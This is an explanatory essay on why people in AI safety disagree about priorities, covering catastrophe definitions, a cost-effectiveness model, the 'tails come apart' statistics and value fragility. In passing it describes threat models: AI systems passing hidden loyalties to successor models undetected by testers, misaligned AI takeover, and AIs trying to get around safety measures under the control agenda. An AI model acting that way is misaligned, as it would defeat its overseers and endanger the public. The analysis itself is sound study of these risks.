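# Why people who share the goal of avoiding AI catastrophe disagree about priorities

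## What do people in AI safety agree on, and how can their priorities still differ?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. The field includes computer scientists who study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, policy specialists who work on laws and treaties, and philosophers who ask which harms matter most. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field's technical work, describes that work as "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects".

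Nearly everyone in AI safety shares the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

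A way to slow or stop AI would help against almost any AI disaster, so people can want one for quite different reasons. Someone who fears that AI will kill everybody wants one, and so does someone who fears that a president will use AI to rule forever. But these two people may well give opposite answers about where the next ten million dollars should go. The word "unintended" in Arb Research's short description excludes the second fear, because a general who orders an AI army to seize the capital intends the harm. Arb Research leaves misuse out of its map, though it grants that work on misuse is relevant.

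### Four disputes

The oldest dispute is over whether to put preventing human extinction ahead of preventing other catastrophes. Many people do because extinction is final. Others answer that a great deal could go permanently wrong even if humans survive. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that even some changes well short of disaster, such as slightly worse institutions that nobody can ever undo, could matter as much as the disasters do.

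Another dispute is about who might seize power. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control, while in an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leader. *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that presents the report, calls this danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

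People also disagree about whether preventing suffering matters more than ensuring that civilisation survives. A surviving civilisation might still contain enormous numbers of miserable beings, and some people think preventing that is more important.

The last dispute is about research. People who fear the same outcome still compete for money and staff because they back different research agendas (programmes chosen to reduce particular risks).

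### What counts as a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes that have little in common, and much confusion comes from using the terms for them interchangeably. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* warns against this.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide without necessarily causing extinction. The term is imprecise. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives a loose definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who thought that an earthquake with 10,000 deaths would not qualify. *Extinction of the human species* gives two thresholds: Bostrom and Ćirković's is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation's is the death of a tenth of the world's population. A tenth of the population is now more than 800 million people, about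 80 times the first death toll, but the world might recover from either loss.

Human extinction means that no members of the human lineage remain alive, including descendants who would count as a new species and people who exist only as computer uploads. Total extinction means that no intelligent life originating on Earth remains, including AI. For most risks, human extinction would probably amount to total extinction for a very long time. AI is different because, as Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out, an AI that killed every human would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. The killing would be a horror whatever came afterwards. But to say that the takeover also makes the *long-run* future worse, one has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

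An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives examples in which humans survive. A nuclear war might leave the survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and keeps *Homo sapiens* around as people keep giant pandas. This would be permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future.

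"Potential" turns out to be a slippery word. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of one day falling. The best future is still possible, so in a strict sense humanity has lost no potential, yet nobody would call this a narrow miss. Greaves therefore prefers to work with expected value, the average value of all the possible futures weighted by how probable each one is. Roughly, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

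E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. In words, the event must cost at least a large fraction of what extinction would cost. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation today and nothing after extinction, and suppose the dictatorship is worth nothing unless it falls. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value drops from 100 to about 1. The loss of 99 easily clears a bar of 90.

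That formula uses extinction as its benchmark, which, as Greaves acknowledges, only works for people who think extinction is enormously bad. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness may not think it is bad, and neither may someone who believes the harm humanity does to other species outweighs the value of its own existence. Such people would need a different benchmark, though Greaves expects them to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe anyway. So people with different values can disagree about what "catastrophe" means before they rank anything.

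Lock-in is an event after which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. *What is lock-in* reports a definition from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Forethought describes one way this could happen. A government that dominates the world trains an AI to enforce a constitution, gives it command of the military and police robots, and stores copies of it in several places. Whenever later versions might have drifted, the government reloads the original to check them. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds, but the AI would keep enforcing the same constitution. Lock-in need not be bad, since a permanent, enforceable ban on torture would also count.

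An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* estimates that about 70 billion land animals were killed for meat each year by 2020, and an s-risk would involve far more suffering than that. Such suffering could arise as a side effect, if a civilisation used huge numbers of digital minds as cheap labour and they turned out to feel pain. It could also be inflicted deliberately, if a sadist or a vengeful AI got hold of the necessary technology, or occur naturally, among animals on other planets that nobody helps.

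The table sorts five invented events by these definitions.

| Event | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Suffering on the scale of an s-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a billion people and society recovers | No | No | No | No |
| An AI kills all humans and builds its own civilisation | Yes | No | Depends on what that civilisation is worth | Depends on how its minds fare |
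| An AI takes control for good and keeps some humans, in a nearly worthless future | No | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A dictator rules the whole world forever | No | No | Depends on the dictator | Depends on the dictator |
| All intelligent life from Earth dies out within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | No |

The goal of avoiding catastrophe rules out all five rows but doesn't rank them. Sometimes the same measures help against all five, so the lack of a ranking does no harm. But sometimes a measure against one makes another worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts.

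If a free future is worth 100 and humanity has a 99% chance of reaching it without the world government, the expected value is 99. With the government, humanity certainly survives, but its future is worth only 95. A voter who considers only extinction should still choose the government, but one who accepts these numbers and counts the whole future should vote against it. If the loss of freedom lowers the future's value by only half a percent, however, the government is the better choice, at 99.5 to 99. Two voters who both count the whole future can therefore disagree because they differ about how much damage an authoritarian institution does.

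AI policy has the same problem. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, singles out the tension between control and distribution. Restricting the most powerful systems to a few people under tight security may help against terrorists, but it also gives those people a chance to take over. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, does not protect against vast suffering if an AI obeys a cruel owner.

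### From a goal to a research agenda

People in AI safety often talk past each other because they confuse goals, threat models, priorities and research agendas. A story in *AI-enabled coups* helps distinguish them.

People in AI safety share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI would cause a given harm. In one threat model, the head of an AI project replaces the human staff with AI systems that answer to nobody else. The project head tells those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which builds it into the one after that. The army, whose testers cannot find the loyalty, buys drones and combat robots that run on the later models, and the robots eventually surround the White House.

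A priority is a judgment about where the next dollar or the next year of work should go. A person can find this story entirely believable and still not give it priority, because another catastrophe seems worse or easier to prevent. A research agenda is the work people then do. To prevent this coup, that might be research on auditing AI models for secret loyalties.

Threat models and research agendas are only loosely connected. An audit that can find a loyalty planted by a human might also find a goal that arose by accident in training, so people with different threat models can back the same agenda, a point the post emphasises. People with the same fear can also back rival agendas. Arb Research describes an agenda called control, in which researchers assume that early powerful AI systems are misaligned and trying to get around safety measures, and try to get useful work out of them anyway.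 It also describes iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. In Arb Research's summary, the case for iterative alignment depends on many assumptions, including that language models don't seem very dangerous and that deception is hard for them. A researcher who fully shares the goal of avoiding catastrophe but rejects those assumptions will think money spent on iterative alignment is badly spent.

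People can also agree on the list of technical problems and still prioritize them differently. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only six to the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification. These counts are a poor measure of the money or staff devoted to each problem. Still, a newcomer who takes both problems seriously has to choose which one to work on, and then choose an agenda.

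### Three numbers behind a ranking

There is a simple way to see how people get from a shared goal to opposite priorities. The worth of work on a risk is roughly

badness of the outcome × its probability × the share of that probability the work removes.

This is a version of a framework that charities and grant-makers have used for over a decade. Holden Karnofsky developed the original around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find good places to give money, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal version in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page. The careers charity 80,000 Hours presents it in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three factors there too:

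- scale, the good done by solving the problem;
- solvability, or tractability, the fraction of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve;
- neglectedness, how large a percentage increase one extra dollar buys.

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. In the shorter formula, badness times probability gives the scale, and the share of the risk removed combines tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Ten million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year and a 1% increase for a field that spends $1 billion. If the two problems are equally tractable, the same gift removes about ten times as large a share of the risk in the smaller field.

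Four hypothetical people are deciding whether to spend one budget on preventing a misaligned AI takeover or on preventing a bad lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship. The badness of each outcome is measured in arbitrary units.

| Person | Takeover: badness × probability × share removed | Score | Lock-in: badness × probability × share removed | Score | Puts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 × 20% × 1/10 | 2.0 | 60 × 5% × 1/10 | 0.3 | Takeover |
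| B | 100 × 5% × 1/10 | 0.5 | 60 × 15% × 1/10 | 0.9 | Lock-in |
| C | 100 × 20% × 1/10 | 2.0 | 500 × 5% × 1/10 | 2.5 | Lock-in |
| D | 100 × 20% × 1/100 | 0.2 | 60 × 5% × 1/10 | 0.3 | Lock-in |

A and B have the same values, but B expects AI systems to be more obedient than A does, and expects people to make worse use of them. Gaps of this size are common in real life. Arb Research lists the chances of AI doom that the leaders of large AI companies have publicly stated, which range from about 0% to 25%.

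C accepts all of A's forecasts but thinks a permanent dictatorship would be five times as bad as an AI takeover, while A thinks it would be a little over half as bad. Perhaps C expects the dictator to be cruel and gives great weight to suffering. This is the only one of the three reversals that comes from the badness column. Even this may not be a difference in values, since C may just have a grimmer forecast of life under the dictator.

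D agrees with A about how bad and how likely each outcome is, but thinks takeover work is already crowded, so the budget would remove only a hundredth of the risk. Much real advocacy also appeals to how neglected a problem is. *AI-enabled coups* claims that the case for working on coups is strong even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but argues that they are very neglected and may be easier to prevent than a failure of alignment.

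So a disagreement about priorities does not by itself show that people disagree about values. B, C and D all say "lock-in first", but for different reasons. B could come round to A's view after seeing better evidence on how AI systems behave, and D could after seeing the field's budgets. Neither kind of evidence would change C's number if it does come from values. An opponent who hears only "lock-in first" can't tell which position someone holds, and may be tempted to assume it is always C's and conclude that the other side doesn't care enough about human survival.

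People can rank the two kinds of work differently even if they disagree less than the people in this example. For A, takeover work scores nearly seven times as high as lock-in work. To reverse that ranking by changing a single number, A would have to raise the badness of lock-in above 400 or lower the probability of takeover below 3%. But several smaller differences can also reverse it, because they multiply. Suppose E thinks lock-in is twice as bad and twice as likely as A does, and thinks takeover work is half as effective. Takeover work then scores 1.0 and lock-in work 1.2, so E's ranking is the opposite of A's. Since the numbers are guesses, two people could differ by a factor of two on three of them without having very different worldviews.

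The formula handles some things badly. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with "global health", so an advocate can raise a cause's score just by defining it more narrowly. A finite badness score also can't express some moral views. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes people who put preventing the most intense suffering before everything else, whatever the quantities.

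The most awkward problem for takeover and lock-in is that work on one risk changes the other. A reply beneath *AI-enabled coups* gives an example. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, and suppose a successful coup would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% might have reason to welcome a coup, and preventing coups would do harm. Someone answered in the same thread that AI systems which seize a country on someone's orders, and then hand over the power, are probably well aligned. If so, a coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, and the case for welcoming one would be much weaker. The same person still conceded that each measure against coups needs checking for its effect on AI takeover. Extra audits of AI models would probably reduce both risks,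 but other measures might reduce one and increase the other.

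## Why do similar value systems rarely pick the same best option?

Two people can agree about almost every project on a long list and still disagree about which one is best. People in AI safety often explain this by saying "the tails come apart", meaning that the best option by one measure is rarely the best by another, even when the two measures are strongly correlated. The tails are the ends of a distribution, where the best and worst options lie.

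Gregory Lewis gave the standard explanation in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which begins with examples from sport. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were very good, but they weren't the best of their time.

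Some cases may involve a hidden trade-off, such as very tall players being clumsy. Lewis thinks these trade-offs are common, but it would be odd if they explained every case, because the pattern turns up almost everywhere. The tallest people aren't the heaviest, for example, and the smartest parents don't have the smartest children. Lewis's own explanation works even if there are no trade-offs.

### The ellipse

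Suppose two people, Ruth and Tom, each score a hundred proposals for AI safety work. Ruth is mostly worried about a misaligned AI takeover and Tom about a dictatorship. We can plot each proposal as a dot, with Ruth's score on the horizontal axis and Tom's on the vertical. If their scores are correlated, the dots form a tilted ellipse, which is thin if the correlation is strong and fat if it is weak.

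An ellipse has rounded ends, so the dot furthest to the right, Ruth's favourite, tends to sit a little below the top of the cloud, and the highest dot, Tom's favourite, tends to sit a little to the left of the right-hand edge. A thin ellipse needs more dots to fill in its rounded end, so if the list of proposals is short and the correlation is strong, Ruth and Tom may well have the same favourite.

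Lewis uses a toy model to explain why the ends are round, measuring everything in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, about one person in 44 is more than 2 SD above average, one in 740 more than 3 SD and one in 32,000 more than 4 SD.

In the model, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and matter equally. Suppose a population has ten people above +4 SD in intelligence and over 400 between +3 and +4. The ten should be about average in conscientiousness, and with so few of them, probably none is above +2. But nine or ten of the 400 should be above +2 in conscientiousness. Someone at +3 in intelligence and +2 in conscientiousness has a total of 5, which beats someone at +4 and 0. The ten smartest people are still richer on average than the 400, but the richest person probably comes from the larger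 group, because it has more chances to include someone who is also very conscientious.

Ruth has one favourite proposal and a dozen others that she thinks are nearly as good. Tom cares about some things that Ruth ignores, and one of the dozen will probably do better on those than her favourite does, so he would choose it instead.

Lewis also gives a geometric version. Treat each set of scores, measured in SD from its own average, as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every item scored. If θ is the angle between the two arrows, then

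cos θ = r

where r is the correlation coefficient. It runs from −1, when one score falls exactly as the other rises, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they match perfectly. If both scores are normally distributed in the usual joint way, the best prediction of one from the other is

expected score on Y = r × score on X

Unless two value systems match perfectly, an option's score under one predicts a less extreme score under the other, and the gap between the two grows in proportion to how extreme the first score is.

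Lewis mistakenly calls the cosine "R-square". R-square is r², the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for, whereas the cosine is r itself. Lewis is right that at an angle of 60 degrees, where r is 0.5, +4 SD on one measure means an expected +2 on the other. But a correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, not half. To explain half, as intelligence and conscientiousness each do for wealth in the toy model, r has to be about 0.71, which makes the angle 45 degrees and the expected score +2.8. The mistake therefore exaggerates how far extreme scores on the two measures diverge for a given share of variance explained, but the argument still holds.

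### The odds of agreement

How often will Ruth and Tom have the same favourite? Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, works through the mathematics for two normally distributed scores with correlation r. If there are only two options, the chance that both people prefer the same one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A simpler way to get the same answer is to divide the angle between the arrows, θ, by 180 degrees, which gives the chance of disagreement. At r = 0.8 the angle is about 37 degrees, so Ruth and Tom disagree about 20% of the time. At r = 0.5 they disagree one third of the time.

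The chance that two people share a favourite falls quickly as options are added. In Gwern's simulations, they need a correlation of about 0.80 to have an even chance of sharing a favourite out of 12 options, and about 0.91 out of 100. At a weak correlation of 0.25, they share a favourite 58% of the time with two options, 18% with ten and 11% with twenty, compared with 50%, 10% and 5% if they picked at random. For any correlation short of perfect, the chance approaches zero as the number of options grows.

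Tom can still rate Ruth's favourite highly even if it isn't his own. The best of 100 options scores about 2.51 SD above average, according to Gwern's table. If Ruth's and Tom's scores have correlation r, her favourite should score, on average, r × 2.51 SD above the mean on his list. With r at 0.8, that is about 2.0 SD, near the 98th percentile.

| Correlation r | Chance that both prefer the same one of two options | Average score one person gives the other's favourite out of 100 | Percentile of that score |
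|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | −1.25 SD | 10th |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50th |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.25 SD | 90th |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.01 SD | 98th |
| 0.95 | 90% | 2.38 SD | 99th |

These numbers illustrate the model and don't measure any real dispute. They show how two people can keep arguing about which option is best even though each thinks the other's choice is excellent.

Ruth and Tom probably also shouldn't limit themselves to choosing between their two favourites. If they add up their scores and take the proposal with the highest total, it scores about 2.38 with each of them in the same model at r = 0.8. Each gives up only 0.13 SD compared with getting their own way, whereas the loser of an argument over the two favourites gives up 0.5 SD. Even if their scores are unrelated, the proposal with the highest total should score about 1.77 with both, around the 96th percentile. Gwern remarks that the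 best all-round candidate will rarely or never come first on any single trait, so selecting for first places is a bad way to find it.

Gwern also warns against arguing that because the best option on A isn't the best on B, A must not matter to B. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, the best options on A and B will differ if the list is long enough. Likewise, if Tom's favourite project isn't the best one for preventing an AI takeover, that is very weak evidence that Tom doesn't care about takeovers.

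### What the correlation would mean in practice

To find r for a real dispute, both sides would have to score the same long list of projects independently. The result would reflect their forecasts as well as their values, as it did for persons A and B in the earlier example.

The correlation would also depend on which options were on the list. Audits that can find hidden goals in AI models should score well with both Ruth and Tom, and incompetent projects should score badly with both, so a list containing both kinds would produce a high correlation. A list of proposals to confine the most powerful systems to a few trusted people might produce a low or even negative correlation, because these could reduce the danger Ruth fears by increasing the one Tom fears. So it makes little sense to ask how correlated two value systems are without specifying the options.

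A project can also rank in a high percentile and still do much less good than the best one. Suppose each extra SD multiplies the good a project does by ten. At r = 0.8, Ruth's favourite falls half an SD short of Tom's own by his values, so in a typical case he would get only about a third as much good from it. Tom could rank it among the best 2% of projects and still be right that funding it wastes most of the money.

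But when projects vary this much, it can also be easier to agree on a winner. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a forum post about noisy trial results, points out that if the best programme is 10 standard deviations better than average, normally distributed errors will hardly affect the estimate of its quality. A project that good would stand out to everyone. But this works only if disagreements stay small as projects get bigger, and disagreements about values often grow with the projects. If Tom gives political freedom ten times the weight that Ruth does, the more freedom a project protects, the further apart their scores will be.

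Lewis thinks this should change little for a single donor. The charity that looks best probably isn't the best, but the donor doesn't know which other charity is, so the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. At most, a donor should be less confident in that choice and might spread money across several charities a little sooner.

### Suspicious convergence

If different goals seldom have the same best option, we should be surprised when someone says that they do. Lewis illustrated this in a later essay with an invented conversation. Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she is mainly interested in human welfare. Oliver then says that giving to the opera is best for human welfare too.

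Eleanor has two reasons to doubt this. The first is chance, which is the only reason the toy model relies on. The second is trade-offs, which matter here because people *try* to do well by a particular measure. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but an elite runner trains for running at the expense of throwing. Similarly, an opera house that does everything it can for opera will pass up chances to help the poor.

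Lewis gives three conditions that make a shared winner more likely:

- There are few options. If Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, the opera would win on most measures.
- The two measures are strongly correlated. The best runner at 100 metres may well be the best at 200 metres, but would be a surprising champion at the discus.
- The distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are fairly common. This tends to stretch the rounded end of the ellipse into a point. Lewis credits this condition to Owen Cotton-Barratt.

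When none of these holds, Eleanor may suspect that Oliver likes opera and looked for reasons to support it. Lewis cautions that Oliver could be biased and still be right. Eleanor might discount his arguments somewhat, as she would those of a religious apologist who presents only the evidence for God. But she should usually keep talking to him, partly because she may be wrong about the bias. Oliver could also easily accuse her of bias in return, and conversations full of such accusations tend to go badly.

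A more useful test is what happens when someone changes their mind. In Lewis's examples from effective altruism, some people become convinced that the far future matters most, then conclude that the best way to help it is the global poverty or animal charity they already supported. They point to a benefit the charity might have for the far future and say that working on the far future directly is too speculative. But the claim that malaria nets improve the far future is also speculative, and people usually don't compare the two.

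This happens in AI safety too. A researcher who has spent five years on an agenda because it might prevent extinction may come to believe that suffering matters more, then conclude that the same agenda is also the best way to prevent suffering. It could be, particularly if there are few agendas to choose from. A less suspicious claim would be that the agenda is best for preventing extinction and also pretty good for preventing suffering. Lewis makes the same point about veganism. It is quite believable that a vegan diet is best for animals and generally better for health and the environment, but much less believable that it is the best possible diet for animals, health, the environment and taste.

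One respectable argument for Oliver's conclusion is that some goals are so hard to pursue directly that a substitute works better. If every direct estimate of a project's effect on the year 3000 is nearly worthless, people may do better by asking which project most improves something they can measure. Lewis's condition is that the substitute must track the real goal more closely than the direct estimates do. Anyone who relies on this argument also needs to explain why their substitute is better than the alternatives.

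Despite these reasons for distrust, Lewis concludes that most work by people in one field deserves support from people in another, because if two goals are even weakly correlated, the best project for one is probably a good project for the other. Lewis adds that this common ground makes moral trade promising, in which people with different values each do better by their own values.

### Judging only the finalists

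Arguments about priorities are usually about a few strong contenders, because nobody at a grant-maker's meeting defends a hopeless project. This makes Ruth and Tom look further apart than they are across the whole list.

Suppose a proposal reaches the final round only if the average of Ruth's and Tom's scores is above 2 SD. A proposal that one of them finds mediocre can get through only if the other loves it, so among the finalists, a low score from one tends to go with a high score from the other. In a simulation of 100,000 pairs of scores with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among the finalists was about −0.54. When the original correlation is 0.8, fewer than 2% of proposals get through, and the correlation among them is roughly zero, though a stricter filter makes it negative.

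Other filters distort the correlation less. If each proposal has to score above 2 SD with both Ruth and Tom, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.13 but doesn't reverse. If the filter uses only Ruth's scores, the correlation weakens, but an extra point from Ruth still goes with the same average rise in Tom's score. A column from the American Mathematical Society quotes the general rule that cutting off the tails of one variable weakens its correlation with others but has no systematic effect on the regression slope. The correlation is weaker only because Ruth's scores now vary so little that Tom's other concerns account for nearly all the variation in his.

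The two could rank the six finalists in opposite order and still have rejected the same ninety proposals, so anyone who watches only the final round will underestimate how much they have in common.

### Do moral views form an ellipse?

The argument so far treats values as scores on a bell curve, but moral views may not fit that model. The blogger Scott Alexander, who praised Lewis's essay, starts with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people's lives are.

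Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. The millionaire is happier by every measure of happiness, so two people can grow up with slightly different concepts of happiness and not notice until somebody asks whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks moral systems likewise agree in ordinary life and diverge at the extremes. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he compares them to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines he compares share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch needn't care which train it is. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, nearly all moral systems agree that people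 should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But at the extremes, in Alexander's caricature, a utilitarian should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer should spend eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

Lewis has a similar explanation of why moral theories agree as much as they do. Philosophers test theories partly against common moral intuitions and drop those that conflict with them too often. The remaining theories therefore agree on familiar cases. But this selection gives us no particular reason to expect agreement on cases that common intuitions don't cover, such as what to do with a galaxy.

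Alexander concedes that the ellipse may be the wrong picture here. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, but a religious believer would see turning the universe into blissful nerve tissue as an abomination rather than a near-best outcome. If that is right, the reassuring part of the table doesn't apply to such choices. Tom might score Ruth's ideal future lowest on his whole list, even though they agree about nearly everything either of them will ever have to decide.

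The decisions people in AI safety make, such as which researchers to hire or which law to support, are mostly ordinary ones, where similar value systems tend to agree. One reader of Alexander's essay proposed sticking to actions that are good under at least several moral systems. That is sensible advice for people who can't remake the universe. But people in AI safety often justify their priorities by appeal to futures in which somebody can, and their judgments about those futures may have nothing in common. In the previous section's formula, these judgments determine how bad an outcome is, so a disagreement about the distant future can change where someone wants to spend money next year.

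The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) describes two groups who disagree about what would make a future great. Some people think it must be recognisably human in its values, and that a future run by AI successors would seem empty however much moral reflection those successors did. Others think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Both want to prevent obvious catastrophes from advanced AI, so they could work together for years. But they "might end up disagreeing quite profoundly on what should come next", though there may be room for trade between them.

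### Value fragility

The most pessimistic version of this idea is value fragility, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when someone very powerful pursues them as far as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed it and illustrated it by imagining human values with one piece missing. If the missing piece were boredom, a civilisation might replay a single perfect experience forever, and if it were consciousness, the civilisation might flourish outwardly with nobody there to enjoy it.

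The closest thing Carlsmith finds to an argument for the general claim is what researchers call extremal Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) Suppose an AI has a slightly wrong version of our values. Among familiar options, the wrong version and the right one are correlated, so the AI seems to behave well. A much more powerful AI searches far more options, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever considered, and the correlation breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better, by the right values, than one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing, so the future the AI builds is also worth roughly nothing.

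Lewis's argument falls well short of establishing value fragility. In the bell-curve model, searching through more options makes Ruth and Tom less likely to share a favourite, but it also makes Ruth's favourite better for Tom. By Gwern's figures, the best of 10,000 options scores about 3.85 SD above the mean, and the best of a billion about 6.07. At r = 0.8, Ruth's choice would then be worth about 3.1 SD to Tom in the smaller search and 4.9 in the larger. The future would be worthless to Tom only if the correlation disappeared at the extremes. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument is far from airtight and needs much more explanation of when and why this happens.

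If the correlation does disappear, the problem applies to humans as well as AI. Yudkowsky thinks a future of endlessly repeated bliss would be worthless, and so would one in which everybody lived inside a machine that simulated good experiences. But Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with such futures. If their values survive careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard those friends are "paperclippers", a term from the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, diverge in the same way. They have similar brains and ways of thinking, and often read the same blogs, yet with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and the negative utilitarians for nothingness.

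People might come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a substantive empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and notes that Yudkowsky's own view gives a reason to doubt it. Events tend to expose false beliefs about the world, but nothing comparable corrects a person's ultimate values. So two people who start with slightly different values could each reflect with perfect consistency and end up far apart. If they did, and if value really were so fragile, nobody could trust anyone else with the future. People couldn't even trust themselves a year from now, because falling in love or reading a persuasive book might change their values.

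Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would create something far better than a universe of paperclips, even with that much power. The conclusion is absurd enough to justify re-examining the assumptions behind it, especially the assumption that one agent takes control of everything and then optimises as hard as possible. Humans have never shared a single set of values. They get along partly through laws, incentives and checks on power, so they don't have to depend on what any one person would do with absolute power. On this view, much of the danger comes from the concentration of power, whoever holds it. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power isn't enough by itself, because a universe divided between AIs that make staples and AIs that make drawing pins would hardly be better than one full of paperclips.

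A commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that if it were bad for us whenever someone with different values joined the world, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already here. But the commenter doubts that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, despite having a larger share of power. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it applies less to a dictator, who doesn't have to trade with the other 8 billion people.

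The most hopeful reply to value fragility is that most human preferences are local. People want a good life for themselves and their families, and they rarely have strong views about what should happen in another galaxy. If one person likes chocolate ice cream and another likes vanilla, both can have what they want without agreeing on the best flavour. With a whole universe of resources to share, many conflicts could end this way. People who make this reply also point out that human brains are much alike, and that moral views have converged on some large questions, such as slavery, even though modern life is very different from the conditions in which humans evolved. People can also bargain over the differences that remain.

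Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also presents bargaining as the main hope. It compares a mostly great future to a small, distant island that a ship is trying to reach. One route is for everyone to accept the right moral view and want to act on it. Forethought thinks a likelier route is for only some people to do so, or for people to do so only partly, with trade or compromise making up the difference.

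This reply is convincing about most people, but less so about the people who argue over AI priorities, because many of them hold views about the universe as a whole. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would want to use every galaxy, and someone who thinks extreme suffering is intolerable anywhere would object to it in other people's territory too. Letting each group live as it likes in its own territory is therefore not enough. Bargains may still be possible, since the other groups might lose very little by keeping extreme suffering out of their territory.

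## Is preventing extinction more important than preventing other catastrophes?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

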